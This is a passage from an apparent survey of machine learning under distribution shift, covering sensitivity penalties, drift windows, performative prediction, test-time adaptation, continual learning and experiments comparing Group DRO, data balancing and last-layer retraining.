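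The penalty works only if the training data already contain a mild form of the later shift. If the table never changes colour during training, the gambler never wins and the penalty does nothing. The prevalence problem also returns. If a disease becomes more common while a hospital collects its data, every feature that reveals the disease drifts too, and hiding the drift means losing those features. Majumdar's second version avoids this by comparing only examples with the same label. Coloured MNIST would also need the second version, because the overall share of red images never changes.

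### Penalising sensitivity to input changes

Some shifts change the input but not the correct label, such as noise in a sensor or a different stain on a tissue sample. Adversarial training fits the model to the worst small change to each input. Penalising how much the features change on average when the input shifts takes less compute.

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, writes $\Delta$ for the change that deployment makes to an input and collects its typical directions and sizes in the matrix $\Sigma_{\text{task}}=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$. The developer chooses a second matrix, $\Sigma'$, and trains on

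$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_\Phi(x)^\top J_\Phi(x)\,\Sigma'\big)\Big]$$

where the Jacobian $J_\Phi(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs. If $\Sigma'$ equals $\Sigma_{\text{task}}$ and the changes are small, the expected value in the penalty is close to the average squared distance that the features move in use. Rajput calls this distance the drift.

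The theory covers a linear model. Let $v$ be the weights that the model would have without a penalty. The penalised weights and their drift are

$$w_\lambda=(I+2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v,\qquad D=w_\lambda^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{task}}\,w_\lambda$$

Suppose the model has two inputs with a weight of 1 on each. In use, noise with a variance of 1 shifts the first input, while the second carries the useful signal. With $\lambda=1$:

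| What the penalty covers | Weight on noisy input | Weight on useful input | Drift | Drift relative to squared useful weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Noisy input only | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Useful input only | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 9 |

An equal, or isotropic, penalty $\Sigma'=cI$ always divides the drift by $(1+2\lambda c)^2$, which is 9 when $\lambda=c=1$. A penalty on the wrong axis leaves the drift at 1 however large $\lambda$ becomes. Rajput's coverage theorem generalises this by showing that, as $\lambda$ grows, the drift goes to zero for every $v$ within the directions of deployment change if and only if $\Sigma'$ penalises all of those directions. The drift can still differ by a constant factor between penalties that cover them all.

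Rajput recommends the isotropic penalty as a default because it needs no knowledge of the deployment changes. Adding equal random noise to all the inputs during training has nearly the same effect. In the last column of the table, however, the isotropic penalty shrinks the useful and noisy weights in the same proportion, so a linear classifier with its threshold at zero makes the same decisions as before, including the errors. Rajput does note that rescaling the features and undoing the rescaling in the final layer changes the drift without changing any prediction.

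In ordinary regression, an equal penalty can do more than rescale the weights, because the weights that the data constrain least shrink the most. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Rajput added strong noise in 16 known directions to small images of clothing. Accuracy was 39.9% without protection, 44.1% when the protection covered the wrong directions, 65.5% when it covered all directions evenly and 75.8% when it covered the right ones. This protection relied on exact knowledge of the noise and removed sensitivity completely. The trainable penalty only discourages sensitivity, and Rajput reports weaker results for it.

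The principle doesn't apply when the shift changes the label, and Rajput leaves out spurious correlations like those in Coloured MNIST. Too large a $\lambda$ lowers accuracy on clean data, because the network becomes less sensitive to the signal as well as the noise.

Matching the penalty to the right directions means estimating them from a sample of changes. A follow-up paper, *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026), gives a rule for deciding whether to trust the estimate. It computes

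$$\tau=\frac{\varepsilon}{g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the likely error in the estimated matrix and $g$ is the gap between the weakest direction that the developer means to penalise and the strongest of the rest. If many directions are almost equally strong, $g$ is small and the sample can't settle which ones matter most. For $\tau$ below one-half, in the linear model and within the chosen directions, the difference in drift between using the estimated directions and using the true ones is at most a constant times $\tau^2$. Halving the estimation error therefore cuts that limit to a quarter.

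The resulting policy penalises the estimated directions when $\tau$ is small, spreads the penalty evenly when $\tau$ is large, and blends the two in between. The cut-off points come from calibration rather than from the theorem. On features from a network that recognises human activities from motion sensors, always relying on the estimated directions did worse than a more cautious approach in all six settings, because the noisy directions overlapped with the useful ones. On slightly rotated pictures of clothing, where the directions were easy to identify, relying on them beat the baseline in all six settings. A small $\tau$ gives no protection if the sampled changes differ in kind from those that occur in deployment.

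### Stating what may change

Each of these losses assumes that a particular part of the process behind the data will change. Aligning features suits a change in how inputs look, as long as the mix of labels stays the same. IRM suits a change in how the unstable features relate to the label, as long as the training environments have already varied that relation in every direction. A sensitivity penalty assumes that the label never changes when the input moves, which is easy to overlook because the penalty term leaves it implicit.

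A causal diagram shows which variables influence which, and marks those whose mechanisms may differ in the new environment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) combines such a diagram with training data to calculate the highest risk a given model could have in the new environment, across all causal models that fit both the diagram and the data.

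In one of their examples, ten yes-or-no causes determine the label, except that a hidden disturbance flips it in 20% of cases. A variable $W$ matches that disturbance almost perfectly in the two training environments but is unrelated to it in the new one. Another variable, $Z$, is an effect of the label and equals it 90% of the time. Otherwise it equals $W$. The mechanisms that generate the ten causes and $W$ can change between environments, but the one that generates $Z$ cannot. The first three columns below are the error rates in the paper, and the last follows from the set-up.

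| Rule uses | Training 1 | Training 2 | New environment | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% | 100% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

ERM would pick the rule with $W$, which fails in the new environment. The rule based on causes is stable, as IRM's theory predicts, but the rule based on $Z$ is far more accurate even though $Z$ causes nothing. IRM's theory favours the causes because it is designed to protect against changes to every mechanism except the label's own. A developer who knows that the mechanism behind $Z$ is fixed can do better with the rule based on $Z$.

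Jalaldoust and colleagues also propose an iterative method, Causal Robust Optimization, that searches for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. It resembles DRO, with the diagram and the data defining the set of possible distributions. The marks on the diagram have to come from knowledge of the application. If the mechanism behind $Z$ does change, the 10% limit no longer holds, and the error of the rule that uses $Z$ could reach 100%.

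## Theory: environments that change over time

The losses in the last two sections prepare a model for a single change from $P$ to $Q$, after which the model is not updated. If the distribution keeps changing, even a model that fits $Q_1$ perfectly goes out of date. The developer then has to decide how much old data to keep and whether the model should keep learning while in use.

### Why change has to be limited

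Suppose that each day, after a forecaster commits to a number, a fair coin flip decides whether the right answer is $+1$ or $-1$. The best forecast is always 0, with a squared error of 1. Someone who knew each day's answer in advance would have an error of 0. No loss function can close that gap, because yesterday's answers contain no information about tomorrow's.

Learning is possible only if the future is related to the past in some way. For example, the distribution may move slowly, or only in a few directions, or in response to the model in a predictable way. Even slow change eventually makes a fixed model inaccurate. If a mean moves by 0.01 per step in one direction, a forecast of it that was exactly right at the start has a squared error of 0.01 after 10 steps and 1 after 100.

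### How much old data to keep

Take such a drifting mean, and suppose the developer observes it once per step with noise of variance 1. The simplest estimate of its present value is the average of the last $w$ observations. Averaging reduces the variance to $1/w$. But the mean may have moved by up to $0.01w$ since the oldest observation in the window, so the drift adds at most $(0.01w)^2$ to the expected squared error. The total is at most

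$$\frac{1}{w}+(0.01w)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^3=5000$, so the best window is about 17.

| Window | Error from noise | Limit on error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.203 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

This calculation treats every observation as if it were as old as the oldest. Using the average age, $(w-1)/2$, gives a tighter bound, with a minimum of 0.054 near $w=27$. Both bounds have a minimum above zero. With a fixed distribution, more history would bring the error as close to zero as the developer liked, but here history older than the window only increases the error. Eight observations per step instead of one would cut the minimum to a quarter of its value, as would slowing the drift to an eighth of its rate.

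Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the same trade-off for classifiers. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between one step's distribution and the next, and let $\nu$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is. Learning from the latest $r$ examples gives an error of order

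$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}}+r\Delta$$

The best window length $r$ is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, which makes the error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. A more flexible model needs a longer window, so drift adds more to its error.

Developers rarely know $\Delta$, and with one example per step they often can't estimate it. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't require it. The algorithm starts from the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Each time, it compares the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$ and finds the candidate function whose average differs most between them. If the difference is larger than sampling noise would explain, the algorithm stops and keeps the window of $r$. The resulting error limit is within a constant factor of the one for the best window. For some model classes, though, the comparison is hard to compute.

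A window is one case of a time-weighted loss:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\ell(f(x_t),y_t)$$

*Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data* (2026) writes uniform weights, windows and exponential discounting in this form. With discounting, $a_t$ is proportional to $\gamma^{T-t}$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. For the drifting mean, the best $\gamma$ is about 0.93, which gives an error bound of 0.054, the same as the best window. How fast the weights fall therefore matters more here than whether they fall gradually or all at once. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) mixes several rates of decay, since a single rate may be too rigid. Weights that only fall with age still have trouble with seasons. For example, a shop preparing for Christmas may learn more from last December than from October.

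### Regret against a moving target

Online learning theory reaches a similar limit without assuming any probability distribution. In each round $t$, the learner commits to parameters $\theta_t$, then sees the loss function $\ell_t$ and incurs $\ell_t(\theta_t)$. The traditional yardstick is the best single setting in hindsight, which is a low standard if no single setting does well. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that may move:

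$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t),\qquad P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$$

The path length $P_T$ is the total distance that the comparison sequence travels. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) proves that, for convex losses with bounded gradients, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, and gives an algorithm that achieves this order. The algorithm's regret per round is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)/T}$, which goes to zero if the target eventually settles. If the target moves by 0.01 in every round, the guarantee levels off at a constant multiple of 0.1.

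Their algorithm builds on online gradient descent, which updates the parameters by $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t)$ and moves them back if they leave the permitted range. The step size $\eta$ acts like the window, since small steps average over many rounds and large steps follow the latest one. The best $\eta$ depends on the path length, which is unknown in advance, so the algorithm runs several copies with different step sizes, each double the one before. It needs only 11 copies for a million rounds, and it gives more weight to the copies with lower past losses.

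Comparing the learner with the best parameters for each round would be a mistake, because noisy data makes those parameters jump about even when the environment has not changed. Zhang and colleagues warn that chasing them leads to overfitting. The theory assumes that the learner sees each round's loss immediately. A spam filter may get that feedback in minutes, but a bank can wait years to find out which borrowers default.

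### How fast a frozen model's loss can change

If labels arrive too late for retraining, a developer may at least want a model whose performance stays steady as the inputs drift. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, bounds how much a frozen model's expected loss $r(t)$ can vary over a deployment of length $T$. If $U$ is a random moment in the deployment, then

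$$\mathrm{Var}_U\big(r(U)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\beta^2T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\,\big\|J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t\big\|^2\,dt$$

Here $\dot X_t$ is the velocity of the inputs, and $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that also appears in sensitivity penalties. Their product is the rate at which the model's score changes. Drift does harm only in directions where the score changes, and even slow drift can do a lot of harm if the score is steep.

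The proof has two steps. The first limits the variance of $r$ to at most $T/\pi^2$ times the integral of its squared slope, because a curve can't vary much unless its slope is large somewhere. For example, if the loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one unit of time, its variance is 0.083 and the limit is 0.101. The second step assumes that the loss changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the score. The bound concerns only how steady the loss is, and a model that is equally wrong throughout has zero volatility.

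The inputs must also move continuously, which excludes a hospital that replaces its scanner overnight, and $P(y\mid x)$ must not change over time. The assumption about $\beta$ is the most fragile, because it can fail even when only the inputs shift. If patients drift towards an age at which the diagnosis is less certain, the expected loss rises even if the score stays flat. Landers adds a remainder term for this effect and tests it on artificial data. When the chance of a positive label was the same for all inputs, flattening the score cut volatility from 0.0092 to almost nothing. When that chance changed sharply with the input, volatility stayed at 0.0055. The bound without the remainder failed in all 400 runs where the chance varied even slightly with the input.

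The theory suggests a training penalty. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions in which the developer expects the inputs to drift, and let the matrix $N$ project onto all the others. With separate strengths for the two kinds of direction, training minimises

$$R_P(f)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\lambda_{\text{drift}}\,\big\|J_f(x)\,V\big\|_F^2+\lambda_{\text{rest}}\,\big\|J_f(x)\,N\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

This is the sensitivity penalty from the previous section, with its directions taken from drift over time. Landers tested it on an array of gas sensors that aged over three years, using a classifier that had 128 inputs and distinguished five gases. Landers trained the classifier on the first two of ten batches, chose the settings and four drift directions using the first five, and reported results for the last five.

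| Penalty | Average loss | Volatility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.646 | 58% |
| Drift directions only | 1.24 | 0.340 | 68% |
| All directions equally | 1.27 | 0.021 | 50% |
| Mainly drift directions | 0.99 | 0.179 | 66% |

The model trained with the equal penalty was the steadiest but the least accurate. The unpenalised network's loss was higher than 1.61, the loss from giving every gas a probability of one-fifth, so some of the improvement probably came from lower confidence. The choice of directions also mattered, as the average loss with four random directions was 2.12. But in a second test, on forecasts of electricity use, random directions did as well as estimated ones. The gas directions came from calibration data in which the gas and its concentration were known, and many deployed systems have no similar data.

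### When the model changes its own data

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains on the new outcomes, it is chasing a shift that its own model caused. Write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying parameters $\theta$. Repeated retraining follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

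Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, when the parameters move by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss is $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same parameters from every starting point.

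Suppose a website forecasts a price $\theta$, sellers respond to the forecast, and the average price becomes $1+\varepsilon\theta$. Squared loss has $\beta=\gamma$, and retraining with it sets the next forecast to $1+\varepsilon\theta$.

| Round | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| Limit | 2 | none |

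At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the forecasts approach 2, which is performatively stable because when the website forecasts 2, the average price is 2 and retraining changes nothing. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, there is a stable point at $-2$, but each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from it by 1.5.

A model is a stable point if no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces itself. The two coincide in the price example if the spread of prices stays the same, but they differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts a probability of $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability becomes $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The stable point is $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum is $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

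With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $X=1$, the stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its squared loss is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. If the event is a loan default, few people would want a bank to minimise this loss, since doing so raises the default rate from 75% to 77%.

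Perdomo and colleagues show that the two points lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss is strongly curved and changes slowly with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that otherwise the stable point can be the worst model available. One example is the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2-\theta z$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, where deploying $\theta$ makes $z=0.75\theta$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ converges to 0. But the loss after deployment is $-0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at 0.

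A penalty on large parameters can make retraining converge to a poor result. In the price example with $\varepsilon=1.5$, adding $\theta^2$ to the loss makes the forecasts settle at 2. The average price is then 4, so the forecast is off by 2, whereas always forecasting 0 would be off by only 1.

When the data respond abruptly to the model, there may be no stable point. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever $\theta$ is at least one-half and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This is a concern for systems that approve or refuse people at a threshold. Neural networks also violate the curvature assumption, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that are not convex in the parameters by changing the assumptions about how the data respond.

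### Training on each new input

The inputs that a system meets in use have no labels, but they still carry information about the deployment distribution. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use a second task that needs no human labels. The computer rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. Both tasks share the network's early layers $\theta_e$, and training minimises the sum of their losses. In use, the network first adjusts those layers to reduce the rotation loss $\ell_s$ on the new image, and then classifies it:

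$$\theta_e\leftarrow\theta_e-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_e}\ell_s(x)$$

The standard version takes ten steps on each image, then restores the old parameters. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated parameters, which helps if the next image comes from similar conditions.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex losses, a small gradient step on the rotation loss also lowers the classification loss if the two gradients point in similar enough directions. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, the agreement between the gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy. Nobody can check this condition on a new image after deployment, because computing the gradient of the classification loss requires the missing label.

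The gains depend on the type of shift. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set modelled on the standard CIFAR-10 one, the error fell from 17.4% to 15.9%, still about twice the error on the original. On video frames of aeroplanes, accuracy was no better than with joint training alone. Many of those frames had black borders that revealed how the image had been rotated, and an aeroplane in open sky can look plausible at any angle.

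### Entropy minimisation and collapse

Tent, a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, needs no second task and no change to the original training. It makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

A 60–40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99–1 prediction has 0.06, whichever label is right. Tent takes one gradient step per batch to reduce this entropy, and changes only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, less than 1% of its parameters. It also recomputes those layers' averages and spreads, which doesn't require a loss function. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, recomputing alone gave an error of 49.9%, and adding the entropy steps reduced it to 44.0%.

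Entropy is a useful guide as long as confident predictions are mostly right. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, it was wrong 71.3% of the time, and adapting it with Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Over a long stream of data, errors can also accumulate, because each update strengthens the model's current predictions, including the wrong ones, and later updates build on them. A model that gives every input the same label with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

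Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested this on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Easy stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed normalisation only | 42.6% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 9.6% |

EATA skips uncertain and repetitive inputs and penalises movement away from the original parameters. RDumb also filters its inputs, but instead of using a penalty it restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps. EATA was the only earlier entropy-based method in the comparison that did better than the unadapted model on every stream, but it did worse when the network was changed to a vision transformer (38.5% against 42.0%). Recomputing the normalisation alone gave more than half of RDumb's gain on the easy stream.

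*RDumb++* (2026) points out that a reset on a fixed schedule can throw away useful adaptation or come after the model has collapsed. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), most continual methods still fail on the hard stream, including ranked entropy minimisation, which *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) introduced to prevent collapse.

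### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A model that adapts to the current images does not need to retain what it learned from earlier ones, and Sun and colleagues suspect that forgetting helped theirs. Other systems have to keep their old abilities while they learn new ones, but training a network on new data alone often destroys what it had learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

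Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to the old task:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the old parameters, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on parameter $i$. Suppose the old value of a parameter is 0, the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_i-1)^2$ and $\lambda=1$. The parameter then moves only to 0.1 if $F_i=9$, but to 0.91 if $F_i=0.1$. The method works well if the new task can use parameters that the old one hardly needed, but if both tasks need the same parameters, it can only improve performance on one by reducing performance on the other.

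Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data, so it changes the data instead of the loss. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter language model on a series of tasks in managing computing platforms. Without protection against forgetting, the model ended up no better than a program that copied the label of the most similar training example. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting, but it requires storing old examples, which privacy rules may forbid.

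Both methods assume that the old behaviour is still right. When the correct answer to an old question changes, a penalty discourages the model from changing its answer, and replay keeps training it on the outdated one. The developer still has to choose how much of the old behaviour to keep.

### Language models that keep learning

Developers now train language models in several rounds, first on general text and then on instructions, preferences and reasoning tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that each round can make a model forget some of what it learned in earlier ones, and that forgetting increased with size among models of one to seven billion parameters. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), Han, Song and Park traced much of this forgetting to the parameters that score rarely seen tokens (words or word pieces). Cross-entropy pushes down the score of every token except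 the correct one, so a token absent from the new data only has its score pushed down. A small change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable set-ups, without any change to the loss.

Test-time training suits language models in one respect: the text they read supplies its own labels, because each next token is the right answer to the task they trained on. The update is an ordinary gradient step on a small set of fast weights $W$ after each chunk of text:

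$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla_W\big[-\log p_W(\text{chunk}\mid\text{earlier text})\big]$$

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, applied this to current open models without special preparation. In models with ordinary attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones, the next-token loss over a book fell by 5% to 8%. One of these models did better with updates and a 2,000-token window than with frozen weights and a 32,000-token window. In hybrid models, the loss fell by less than 1%. Most of their layers already keep a running summary that changes with each token, so the gradient step added little.

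The models reached a lower loss without remembering what they had read. Cutting a document to its last 2,000 tokens reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one retrieval test from 87% to 40%. With its weights updated on the whole document, the model scored 38%. The updates had captured style and vocabulary. Designs that prepare a model for such updates may do better. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing layers and matches the update's objective to next-token prediction. Saka notes that papers on such methods report retrieval gains, but only after tens of billions of tokens of extra training.

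Saka also tried to store chosen facts by repeating them in training. After thirty facts, a model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. The model lost about 24 of those 38 points by leaving out the required answer marker, and the rest by reasoning worse. A different loss worked far better for storing a rule. Saka put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgements on new cases, and trained the model to give the same judgements without the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.86, compared with 0.88 when the rule was in the prompt. Training on repeated text of the rule changed the same parameters but left the model at 0.50, although it could recite the rule perfectly.

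For individual facts, Saka recommends an external store that the model reads from. *DYNA* (2026) does this with a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and never changes the model's parameters. The model therefore can't forget anything, but how it uses the facts also remains fixed by its original training.

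## Controlled experiments: specialised losses against ordinary training

There are theoretical reasons both for and against expecting a new loss to work. In controlled experiments, the outcome depends a good deal on how carefully researchers tune ordinary training and on which data they use to choose the final model.

### Group DRO on known groups

Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, three tasks in which they knew the spurious feature. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the network has to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men, so a network can do well by treating every man as dark-haired. In MultiNLI, the network has to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words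 such as "never" are a misleading clue because they appear mostly in contradictions.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. The average accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Task and settings | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
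| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both fitted nearly every training example, and changing the loss made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the theorems on reweighting predict. Waterbirds was an exception, where Group DRO gained 17 points. When a strong penalty kept the networks from fitting every training example, ERM's accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds training images was 35.7%, against 97.5% for Group DRO.

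Strong regularisation hurt ERM, so comparing the two methods at equal strength favours group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method separately. ERM's worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, with average accuracy one to four points lower than ERM's. But giving the groups equal weight, with no worst-case objective, already achieved 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal weights scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

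### Balancing the groups instead

If equal weights account for most of the improvement, the special loss may be unnecessary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested the even simpler method of discarding examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest, then running ordinary training. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They also added a fourth task, CivilComments, in which the network identifies toxic online comments and may be misled by mentions of religion, race or gender.

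For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test data:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal group weights | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
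| Balanced subsample | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

ERM's worst-group accuracy in Idrissi and colleagues' study was 32 points higher on CelebA and 22 points higher on Waterbirds than Sagawa and colleagues had found. The two studies differ in several details, but the most likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues tuned more of the settings together, including the batch size. Both improvements came without a new loss, and both are larger than any difference between methods in the table.

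Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, the balanced subsample averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%, and one pass through the data took about 5 minutes with the subsample instead of 39. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that MultiNLI is different because the misleading words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so the network has to learn a lot besides ignoring them. A balanced subsample keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, which would remove most of the examples the network needs for this. Group DRO keeps all the pairs and could correct a mild bias with a mild change of weights.

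They also repeated the selection using only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping. Worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points with group DRO and 12 with equal weighting, but by 1.5 with the balanced subsample. These results also fit the theorems on reweighting.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognise a waterbird, or it may have learned to but still rely on the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) distinguished between these explanations by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ERM network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but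 their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the ERM network's features and replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one by logistic regression on a part of the validation set in which every group was the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to the published Group DRO results of 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, still below Group DRO's 77.7%. Last-layer retraining learned from validation examples that the Group DRO runs used only for choosing settings, but unlike Group DRO, it needed no group labels for the much larger training set.

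Retraining the last layer can only use features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. They could recover the harder feature, the vehicle, with high accuracy when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, but not when it matched in all of them. Image networks also tend to classify by texture instead of shape. Retraining the last layer on images without their original textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on such images raised it to 81%, but that network was only 60% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76% for the original.

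Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Environments that nobody has seen

Developers often don't know which groups matter, and the system may face an environment that was not in the training data. By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of losses for this problem, but had tested them with different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image data sets, each divided into environments such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each environment served in turn as the test environment,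 while the networks trained on the others.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, Group DRO with environments as groups, and several that align features, such as CORAL and domain-adversarial training. They tested each method with 20 random combinations of settings for each test environment and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. They also tried three rules for choosing the final model. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven data sets.

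| Data used to choose the model | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
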